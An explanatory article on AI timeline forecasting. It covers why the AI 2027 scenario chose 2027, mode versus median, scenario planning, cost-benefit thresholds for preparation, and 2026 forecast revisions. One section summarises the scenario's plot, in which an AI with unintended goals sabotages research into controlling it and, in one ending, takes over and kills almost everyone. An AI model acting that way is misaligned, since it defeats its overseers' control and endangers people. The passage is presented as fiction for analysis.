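# Why AI safety planners use short timelines such as 2027, and what the choice costs

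## What does it mean to plan for a particular AI timeline?

An AI timeline is a view about when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. People who work on the dangers of advanced AI need one because much of what they might do takes years. Treaties, doctorates and new research fields, for example, may achieve nothing if that AI arrives before they mature. Strictly, a timeline is a set of probabilities for each year from next year to past the middle of the century, though in conversation people usually shorten it to a single date.

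It is hard to work out what a company or ministry should do for every possible AI arrival date at once, so planners often pick one year and ask what they would want to have ready by then. That year is often earlier than the one they think most likely. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes people at every kind of task during 2027, though most of the authors expected this to happen later.

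### Arrival of what?

Two people who both say "2030" may be predicting quite different events. Four milestones come up again and again:

- Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people at nearly all mental work, though authors draw the line in different places.
- An automated coder is AI so useful that the company running it would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a definition from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the research group behind the 2027 story.
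- Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems can do all the work of improving AI without people.
- Transformative AI is AI able to change the world on the scale of a civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, puts it.

The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. The two questions describe nearly the same machine, so some of the 69-year gap must come from their wording. That is a good reason to be careful with any date given without a definition. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin,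 Ord counts "forecasting very different things while using the same words" among 14 common mistakes.

A timeline can also end at an event rather than an ability. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time*: AI having some impact in the physical world, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, AIs being visibly in charge, and everyone being dead. For planning, the point of no return arguably matters more than the date a laboratory passes some test, since work that produces results afterwards is mostly wasted. Ord chooses transformative AI as his end point for much the same reason. People generally want their plans to succeed before it arrives, and it will probably disrupt any that haven't.

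Forecasts can also be conditional. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors were long vague about whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. In AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they chose the second, so their dates now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. For someone planning to bring about a slowdown, those dates indicate how much time is available if the plan fails.

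### The likeliest year and the halfway year

Forecasts by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, make a convenient example because he publishes his whole probability distribution. In March 2026, Ord described the distribution Kokotajlo then held for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a demanding version of AGI. The most likely single year, called the mode, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would have arrived by then. His median, the date by which he gave arrival a 50% chance, was 2030.

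The median is the 50th percentile date, and other percentiles work the same way. A forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival by their 10th percentile date and a 90% chance by their 90th. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile fell in 2027 and his 90th after 2050. His 80% range runs between those dates, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true date lies outside it.

The most likely year for AI to arrive can be one by which it probably won't have arrived, because "most likely" only means that 2028 has a higher probability than any other single year. In an invented forecast that fits his summary, the chance of arrival is 10% by the end of 2027, 17% during 2028, 12% during 2029 and 11% during 2030. The total chance is then only 27% by the end of 2028, and it doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030. The other half of the probability is spread over the decades after that, at a few per cent a year at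 first and then less. AI that doesn't exist yet can't arrive before today, so the curve has only a couple of years to rise to its peak but decades to fall. This long decline, called the right tail, makes the median later than the peak.

A textbook curve makes the effect exact. Suppose that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ (a log-normal distribution). If the median wait is $m$ years, the peak comes after $m e^{-\sigma^2}$ years, which is always sooner than $m$. With a median of four years and $\sigma = 0.83$, the peak comes after two years. Raise $\sigma$ to 1.2, leave the median where it is, and the peak comes after less than one. So a forecaster who becomes less sure, without changing the median at all, can end up with an earlier modal date. (Kokotajlo's tail is fatter than this curve would make it. With the first set of numbers the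 90th percentile comes about twelve years out, and his was at least twice as far.)

Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote, in his part of the AI Futures Project's model write-up, that he saw about a 6% chance of there still being no AGI in 2050. That would put his 90th percentile before 2050, but Ord puts it after. Perhaps Kokotajlo had changed his mind by March, or perhaps Ord read the chart a little loosely, but the forecast has the same shape either way.

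Confusing modes with medians has caused public misunderstanding. Around the turn of 2026, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. Lifland replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the reporters had compared the old modal year, 2027, with new figures that were either medians or the output of a model run on median settings. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but his median for AGI had gone from 2028, not 2027, to the end of 2030 in about nine months.

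Two weeks after Ord's essay, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for top-expert AI back toward the present by about a year and a half, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than the group expected. The spring figures still illustrate well how to read a distribution, but they are a poor guide to what Kokotajlo thinks now.

### Forecast, scenario, plan

Suppose, to borrow an example from Ord, that a mayor hears there is a 20% chance that the volcano next to the town will erupt next year. That is a forecast, a statement of how likely something is. The mayor's staff then write out how an eruption might unfold hour by hour, with ash closing the main road before the schools have emptied. That is a scenario, one possible course of events described in enough detail to show what the town would face. The decision to widen the back road and hire buses is a plan. The plan can make sense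 even though an eruption is unlikely, and a year without an eruption would not make the scenario a failed prediction.

With AI, people make both complaints, partly because the documents themselves don't keep the distinctions clear. Detail makes a scenario useful but also less likely to come true as written. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of being right on all ten. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland agreed that many of the concrete events in his scenario were probably unlikely individually, as some of the details of any real future would be. He said that he and his co-authors had tried to get the most important points right. He also acknowledged that people could debate whether the "most likely" date should mean the median or the mode.

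People wrote such stories for strategists long before they worried about AI. Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, described in detail how nuclear wars might begin and unfold, because there were no past nuclear exchanges to extrapolate from. He took the word "scenario" from the film business. The oil company Shell made the method famous in business. Around 1970 its planners, including Pierre Wack, began giving managers several contrasting futures instead of a single forecast. In one of them, the oil-producing countries forced up the price of oil, so Shell's managers had at least thought about that possibility when it happened in 1973.

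Scenario planning still means roughly what it meant at Shell. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes the method for AI policy, describes it as a way of testing strategies across several plausible futures when neither experts nor forecasters can reliably predict which one will happen. The scenarios often differ in when AGI arrives. The economist Anton Korinek, for instance, worked with three cases: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. A planner can then check whether each proposed policy helps in all three cases or only one. If it helps in only one, the planner needs to forecast how likely that case is.

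Scenario planners usually ask that a scenario be plausible and worth thinking about, but not that it be the most likely. The European think tank CFG (the Centre for Future Generations) followed this rule quite strictly in a set of AI scenarios it finished in 2025. Its researchers started with the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States holds only a narrow lead over China. They threw out combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. They considered assigning probabilities but decided against it. They also dropped one combination they thought perfectly plausible, in which powerful freely downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because a future with misuse gives policymakers more to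 prepare for.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* that their goal was instead predictive accuracy. They called the scenario their best guess, but also one of many possible futures. It has one storyline that splits into two endings, whereas CFG has a range of storylines. This makes it closer to a forecast than most scenarios in the Shell tradition, and makes its choice of year look more like a prediction than it would elsewhere. It is not a plan either, since its authors say explicitly that they are not recommending the events they describe.

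A plan has to account for how likely a timeline is, but also for how bad the outcome would be, whether anyone can do anything about it, and what happens to the plan if the date is wrong. On the last point, Mowshowitz rejects any plan that needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would leave, as well as any plan that assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

### Planning for a date that will probably prove too early

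So why would careful people plan for a date they think will probably prove too early?

For some of the people who prompted this question, 2027 no longer looks early. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, all expect AI research to be fully automated sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress much. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster.

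Outside the group, opinion is more divided. Mowshowitz puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, long a sceptic of short timelines, gives around a 20% chance that AI improving itself will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Ord's median for transformative AI, when he spoke to Wiblin in July 2026, was 2038. Erdil and Ord both think some preparation for 2028 is sensible, even though neither expects the development he forecast to have happened by then. The puzzle would remain after 2027, since a planner can always choose a date earlier than the median.

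People give three reasons for planning around an early date. The first is simplicity, since a world one or two years away resembles the present one and is easier to describe and plan for. The second is plausibility, since the early date is likely enough that a responsible planner can't leave it out. The third is priority, the claim that an early arrival deserves more attention than its probability alone would justify, because effort may do more good if AI comes soon. The main drawback is that a plan fitted to today's companies, governments and technology becomes less realistic the later AI arrives.

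## Why was 2027 chosen when most of the authors expected a later date?

When Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues started work on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, the lead author, thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2027. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median estimate had moved to 2028. They kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have meant rewriting a nearly finished story. People who follow AI had also grown used to hearing 2027, and a story that moves from one likely step to the next tends to end early anyway.

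### Who else was saying 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until spring 2024, probably did the most to link 2027 with AGI. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published that June, he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He based this on extending existing trends. The computing power behind the leading models was growing about threefold a year, and so was the efficiency of their algorithms, so together they gave roughly tenfold growth a year. Companies were also learning to turn chatbots into agents that could carry out longer tasks. Aschenbrenner compared the difference between OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-4, released in 2023, to that between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. Four more years at the same pace would bring another jump of that size by 2027.

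He also gave a reason to expect AGI either soon or much later. Spending on chips and power stations can't keep multiplying for ever, so he thought its growth would have to slow around the end of the decade. Anyone who accepts that will put a lot of probability on the next few years and spread the rest thinly over the decades after, so the most likely year in their forecast will come well before the median.

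For Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, 2027 was also towards the early end of a range. In October 2024 he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that what he called powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In February 2025, after a summit in Paris, he said it would possibly come by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

Amodei seems to have expected a much tamer event than Kokotajlo's team did, though. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would pack a century of technological progress into a decade, and he told people who expected anything wilder to "touch grass". Kokotajlo's team still called his essay commendable in a footnote to *AI 2027*.

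A shorter scenario from late 2024, *Dave Kasten's AGI-by-2027 vignette*, has the year in its title. Kasten, a former management consultant, wrote it in a 90-minute workshop at an AI conference called The Curve. In his story, Anthropic builds AGI in early to mid 2027, about three months ahead of OpenAI and six ahead of Meta. Making models bigger stops improving them for a while, and the companies respond by having half-automated researchers try many additions to existing models at once. Kasten didn't argue for 2027 over, say, 2029. He was exploring how AGI might come about "if it happens soon", and he said he held the result very loosely.

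Hardly any of Kasten's readers questioned 2027 either. Several did question why superintelligence doesn't arrive in the story until about 2037, because they couldn't see what would delay it for ten years. Kasten replied that he had added the gap as he was running out of time, and had wanted to provoke debate. He considered changing the year to "203X" before posting, but decided to leave it as he'd written it in the workshop.

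These three men did not reach the same year independently. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had been colleagues at OpenAI. Kasten wrote his vignette at a workshop run by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and two others. By then, those four had spent most of a year on their own 2027 scenario.

### What happens in the story

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI to do AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than people could improve them alone. In early 2027, when AI is close to taking over all of the company's programming, China steals a copy of its best model and the race between the two countries tightens. Over the rest of the year each generation of AI helps to build a better one, until the newest surpasses the best humans at every mental task. By then the AI also has goals that its makers didn't intend. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging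 research into controlling it, someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company managers and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they decide not to, and the AIs build an economy of robots that make more robots, arrange a peace deal with China's AIs that serves only the machines, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI and ends up with systems that share human goals, though its staff never have time to make sure of this.

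The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In August 2021, Kokotajlo had written a similar but rougher scenario, in which he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

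### How the year got into the title

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo. They set the arrival of AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time. Lifland recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo felt AI had already become very good at most things except long, multi-step tasks, so companies mainly needed to train it for those. Kokotajlo has said he also used a very crude version of a forecasting model that the team later refined and published alongside the story.

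Kokotajlo's forecast then moved, but the team kept the story's dates. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's drafts to make them more readable, gave two reasons in *Introducing AI 2027*: the year was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and it "would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo similarly said that the team considered moving everything about a year later, but this would have taken a lot of extra time and, he thought, wouldn't really have changed any of the implications. He said they would have rewritten the story if their later modelling had persuaded them that 2027 was implausible.

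Lifland explained on AXRP that the team could easily adjust the figures for computing power after the fact, but that moving the arrival of AGI to 2028 or 2029 would have been a pretty large job. The claim that little would have changed is more doubtful. In the story, the leak to the newspaper comes in October 2027, and the committee votes soon afterwards. A one-year delay would have put the leak within weeks of an American presidential election, which would surely have affected what the officials on the committee were willing to do. But one year probably does make little difference to the larger question of whether people can stay in control of AI that improves this fast.

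Accounts differ slightly on when the median moved. Kokotajlo and Lifland both remember the median being 2027 when they began drafting. Alexander thinks the project began in the summer of 2024 and that the median moved from 2027 to 2028 between then and publication. But one reader who had followed Kokotajlo's statements had the impression that it was already 2028 when the writing started. The people who did the work are more likely to be right, although they were relying on memory and may not all have had the same milestone in mind. Alexander's date is for the "intelligence explosion", when AI starts improving itself faster and faster. Lifland wasn't sure whether the original 2027 figure was for AGI or for superintelligence. Those two could easily be a year or more apart, a gap as large as the disagreement.

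Kokotajlo's colleagues expected AGI later than he did. According to a note the team added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, and Lifland's was about 2031. One author put the scenario at around his 20th percentile. Alexander called it an 80th percentile fast scenario, which means much the same thing.

According to Lifland, the scenario used 2027 because it was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a mixture of views. Giving one person the final say seemed better than designing by committee, and the others found 2027 plausible enough that they were happy to help. Lifland later said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a year between Kokotajlo's view and everyone else's. He also thinks he gave some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon, though he wasn't sure whether this affected the outcome.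 He denied that anyone had explicitly picked the year because it would spread well.

The team disclosed this in the first footnote of the original, where they wrote that their medians were somewhat later and that the story showed something like their mode. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily misunderstand the date, because the main text of *AI 2027* describes the events of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". This refers to the pace of those events. The team's central estimate was that AI would take about a year to get from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, whenever that year began.

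Lifland's rule of thumb is that it's fine to set a scenario at the mode as long as this lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentile dates and the author is open about it. That range is generous, since it covers 70% of the probability. The year 2027 passes easily for Kokotajlo, and it passes for the colleague who had it near his 20th percentile. It's less clear for whoever had a median of 2035. If that person's forecast were log-normal, with a median wait of about ten years from publication, $\sigma$ would have to be about 1.3 to put the end of 2027 as high as the 15th percentile. The 85th percentile would then fall in the 2060s. Somebody might well believe that, but it is a very wide forecast. Because the rule allows such a wide range, it depends mostly on the author being open, and some readers have objected that a footnote can't make up for a year in the title.

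### Why a step-by-step story finishes early

Someone planning a new kitchen usually goes through the job in order, from the plumber to the tiler to the cabinets. Each step will most likely go as intended, so the plan includes no burst pipe or bankrupt supplier. Any one of these mishaps is unlikely, but it's quite likely that at least one will happen and make the kitchen late.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, largely shares the AI 2027 team's fears, but in *Thoughts on AI 2027* he called their story "unrealistically smooth". He wrote that the following 30 months might include a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, a drastic new law or a scandal that brings down an important chief executive. Adding a few such events would make the story more realistic overall, though less likely to come true as written.

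A scenario can be more likely than any other and still probably not happen. As an invented example, suppose there's a 20% chance that AI development runs smoothly and an 80% chance that exactly one of eight equally likely mishaps causes a long delay. Each mishap then has a 10% chance, so the smooth scenario is twice as likely as any other, even though there's an 80% chance it won't happen.

Lifland described the same trap on AXRP. If there is a 3% chance each month of something really extraordinary, a writer who picks the likeliest outcome every month will leave it out every month. From April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 33 months, though, and over that period the chance of at least one such event is $1 - 0.97^{33}$, or about 63%. He said that the team had tried to avoid making the story too normal, and probably hadn't gone far enough. (The drawback of including wild events, he added, is that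 each one gives critics more ammunition.)

Surprises can also speed up progress, and Harms gave a hardware breakthrough as an example. But he argued that such surprises can't save as much time as setbacks can add, and the team's own estimates illustrate this. The team thought the year-long progression from research engineer to superhuman AI could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. It could therefore take as little as about two and a half months, saving nearly ten months, or as long as five years, adding four.

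This lopsidedness makes a step-by-step story early even if nothing dramatic ever happens. Suppose that AI has to pass through four stages, and the length of each follows a log-normal curve with a median of 12 months and $\sigma = 0.8$. The likeliest length of one stage is

$$12\,e^{-0.8^2} \approx 6.3 \text{ months},$$

so a writer who gives every stage its likeliest length gets to the end in about 25 months, or 2.1 years. If the lengths are independent of one another, the likeliest total is actually about four years and the median total is about five. The chance of finishing all four stages within 2.1 years is only around 2%.

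The schedule is unlikely to be met because each stage has only a 21% chance of being as short as the writer made it. All four have to be about that short, or one has to be even shorter to make up for the others. There is also a 30% chance that at least one stage takes three years or more, which would be enough to miss the schedule.

The result depends a great deal on independence. Suppose instead that whatever slows one stage slows all of them in the same proportion. The total is then simply four times the length of one stage. Its median is exactly four years and its peak is at 2.1 years, so the writer who added up the likeliest lengths would have found the likeliest total after all. Here are both cases, with one in between:

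| Relation between the stages | Likeliest total | Median total | Chance of finishing within 2.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 4 years | about 5 years | about 2% |
| Half correlated | about 3 years | about 4.5 years | about 12% |
| Fully correlated | 2.1 years | 4 years | 21% |

("Half correlated" means a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of any two lengths.)

In real AI progress, the stages are probably partly correlated. A shortage of chips or money would slow every stage, but difficulty in training AI to work on its own for a month may have little to do with difficulty in teaching it which experiments are worth running. The fully correlated case puts the early date at the 21st percentile, almost exactly where one author put 2027, but that is a coincidence because the numbers in the example are invented.

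The step-by-step explanation only partly accounts for the choice of 2027. Harms thought the team had repeatedly imagined the most plausible next step and arrived at the date that way. But by Kokotajlo's account, he first set the year from his median forecast, and the team then wrote the steps to reach it. Lifland has also said that by "mode" the team meant the most likely year in its forecast of when AI would arrive, not the end of a chain of likely steps.

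The explanation works better for why they were still comfortable with 2027 after the median had moved. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* Harms has people losing control of AI at the end of 2027 in the likeliest single story, and around 2030 or 2031 in the median one. He pointed out that the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold had curves of much the same shape at the time, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031. The people forecasting there hadn't needed to write a story to get an early peak. (The sites and the scenario used different definitions of AGI, so the years don't match exactly.)

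### Why the next scenario used 2030

The same group, AI Futures Project, used a later date in its next scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In that scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had done nothing, but they agree in 2029 not to race and delay it until 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

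AI Futures Project says it fixed the dates because a concrete scenario needs a concrete timeline. It expects companies to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and would like governments to adopt something like Plan A soon because nobody knows how much of that time is left. Those are good reasons for choosing some year in the range, but they would support 2028 or 2033 about as well as 2030.

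Setting superintelligence in 2030 does suit the plan. For the agreement to work, each country needs equipment to monitor the other's data centres, and Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this would take one or two years to get ready. If superintelligence had been due in 2027, as in the first story, governments would have had hardly any time to install the equipment. And 2030 wasn't especially early by the group's own forecasts. After the group's spring update, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was roughly 2029, so he probably expected superintelligence around 2030.

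Alexander gave a fuller argument for roughly when the delay should end. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and a country that had hidden 1.5% of its AI chips from inspectors could use them to build a decisive military AI in somewhat more than ten years. The group therefore wanted to finish making AI safe within a decade or two. It guessed that by about 2040 people might trust AI enough to give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons.

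In the scenario, AI begins improving itself towards superintelligence soon after that. Alexander admitted that this last step comes so quickly "just for narrative flow". He said that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long.

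## How likely is an early date, and how likely does it need to be?

Whether it makes sense to plan for 2027 depends on how likely AI is to reach a given milestone by then, and on how likely that has to be before anyone should prepare for it. People often confuse these two questions. A sceptic who says AI probably won't take over research next year needn't disagree with a planner who says it might.

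### What chance is enough?

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord describes a mistake he expects government ministers to make with AI. Experts tell a minister that transformative AI could come in two years or in thirty. The minister prefers thirty, notices that it falls within the credible range, and carries on as before. Ord compares the minister to the mayor of a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor could correctly say that the volcano probably won't erupt, but the town would still face that risk of disaster.

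The mayor needs to compare costs. Suppose that some preparation costs $C$ and would prevent harm worth $B$ if the volcano erupts. With a probability $p$ of eruption, it is worth paying for when

$$pB > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B}.$$

Suppose hiring buses and widening the back road costs £50 million and would prevent £500 million of harm. The threshold is 10%, so at 20% the mayor should go ahead. Moving the whole town might cost £600 million and prevent £1 billion of harm, so it would need a chance of at least 60%. A leaflet showing the escape routes is probably worth printing even at 1%.

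The mayor therefore can't decide how much to spend from the probability alone. Suppose a second road would cost another £50 million but prevent only £100 million more harm, because most people could already escape by the first. If the chance of an eruption is still 20%, the second road's expected benefit is £20 million, so the mayor shouldn't build it.

An eruption is always bad for the town, but AI could arrive early and go well, so a planner also has to multiply by the chance that it goes badly. People who think AI could kill everyone set $B$ so high that almost any $p$ would justify preparing. But the same calculation would have justified emergency measures in 1970, so a high $B$ is not enough. A planner still has to show that the date is plausible and that the preparation would work.

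The mayor also can't wait for smoke before starting roadworks that take nine months if the volcano gives only two weeks' warning. Ord thinks AI is similar, because he expects the uncertainty to last until events are so close that only crude responses are possible. But the same reasoning rules out some preparations. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate can't protect against AI that arrives in two, however likely that is.

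### What forecasters expect

Here are some forecasts with their milestones. The "superhuman AI researcher" is the AI Futures Project's version of full automation of AI research, reached when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human ones.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
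| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland | December 2025 | Automated coder | Median early 2032 |
| Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 2026, before November | Full automation of AI research | About 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
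| Toby Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | Cited by Ord in March 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Even forecasts with later medians allow for an early arrival. Ord's median for transformative AI was twelve years away, but his 80% range ran from three years to a hundred, and he gave it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. The mayor sees about the same chance of an eruption, but within one year rather than five.

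Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, gave his figures in reply to Ord. He said they leaned towards his own view of the arguments, and that deferring to other experts would widen his forecast and move its median later.

AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. It moved them later in the months up to December 2025, when it released a new model. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group said it based its overall views only partly on modelling and otherwise on "intuition".

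By April the medians had moved earlier again. AI Futures Project had been tracking METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to about one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

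In August the dates hardly moved, though the method changed a good deal. AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive. One used AI company revenue. The other, which the group trusted most, used coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

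$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

giving a date around May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on how much AI was already helping, which nobody knew precisely. In an April survey, Anthropic staff put their own uplift at about 4. With the same doubling time, that figure brings the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 would push the date back to spring 2030, though it came from a METR study that METR thought had underestimated the effect.

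All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for a little more confidence. The agreement justifies only a little, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

### Is the world keeping pace with the story?

Forecasters can also write a detailed scenario, check later how far events have progressed through it, and lengthen or shorten the rest of its timeline to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first did this in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each measurable prediction a speed, where 1 meant that events were moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 meant half as fast. The overall speed was about 0.65, though averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 0.75 or more.

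By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. Kokotajlo calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. A rough calculation gives similar dates. If the story reaches that point around January 2027, 21 months after publication, then at 75% speed the same progress takes $21/0.75 = 28$ months, until August 2027. At 60% it takes 35 months, until March 2028.

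The average combines very different results. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, noted that the story had the biggest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was already at about $65 billion. Public attention to AI had barely risen in one survey, which the group called its biggest predictive error. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, but it hadn't done so in reality. Uplift in AI research was also well behind the story, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of the story. This miss matters because the rest of the plot depends on AI speeding up AI research.

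Most other forecasters had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of events and found that "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting geopolitics, had underestimated AI most. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

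Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who heard them say "six months" and assumed six to eighteen months would have predicted quite well.

Another forecaster had to revise even sooner. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained that in January she had expected METR's time horizon for software tasks, at 50% reliability, to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the best model was already at around 12 hours, up from about five. (The measurement was very rough, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours.)

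Past errors in one direction don't guarantee that the next will go the same way, and these scores mostly come from things that are easy to measure. Still, the errors are a reason not to dismiss an early date simply because AI forecasts are usually hype.

### Forecasts that assume nobody brakes

Since August, the AI Futures Project has based its dates on the assumption that nobody slows AI down. These dates are earlier than when the group would expect the events to happen, because they exclude futures in which a government or the AI companies slow development, and AI arrives later in nearly all of those.

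Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes. The same forecaster sees a 30% chance that somebody does intervene, and firmly enough to delay it past that date. The chance that it really happens by the end of 2028 is then

$$0.7 \times 50\% = 35\%.$$

The gap between the 50% and another person's 35% may reflect a disagreement about politics rather than technology, or no disagreement at all.

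The group thinks a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown is more informative than one that tries to guess how much slowdown there will be. That makes sense for people who want to know what happens if they fail to act, but a ministry deciding how many staff to hire also needs the second kind. The gap between the two could grow as the technology gets closer, because evidence that AI is speeding up makes the conditional forecast earlier and may also frighten governments into acting. It's also unclear how the conditional forecast should treat a war over Taiwan or a stock market crash, which could slow AI a great deal without anyone intending it.

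### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The largest recent revision came from a single report. METR staff spent eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026, examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that they measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

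The figure is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, so outsiders can't check it. METR added that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

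Even so, doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the pace of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the reasons. (She works at METR, but didn't work on the report or see the redacted parts.) AI improves partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, then algorithmic progress has to go three times as fast to double the total:

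$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.$$

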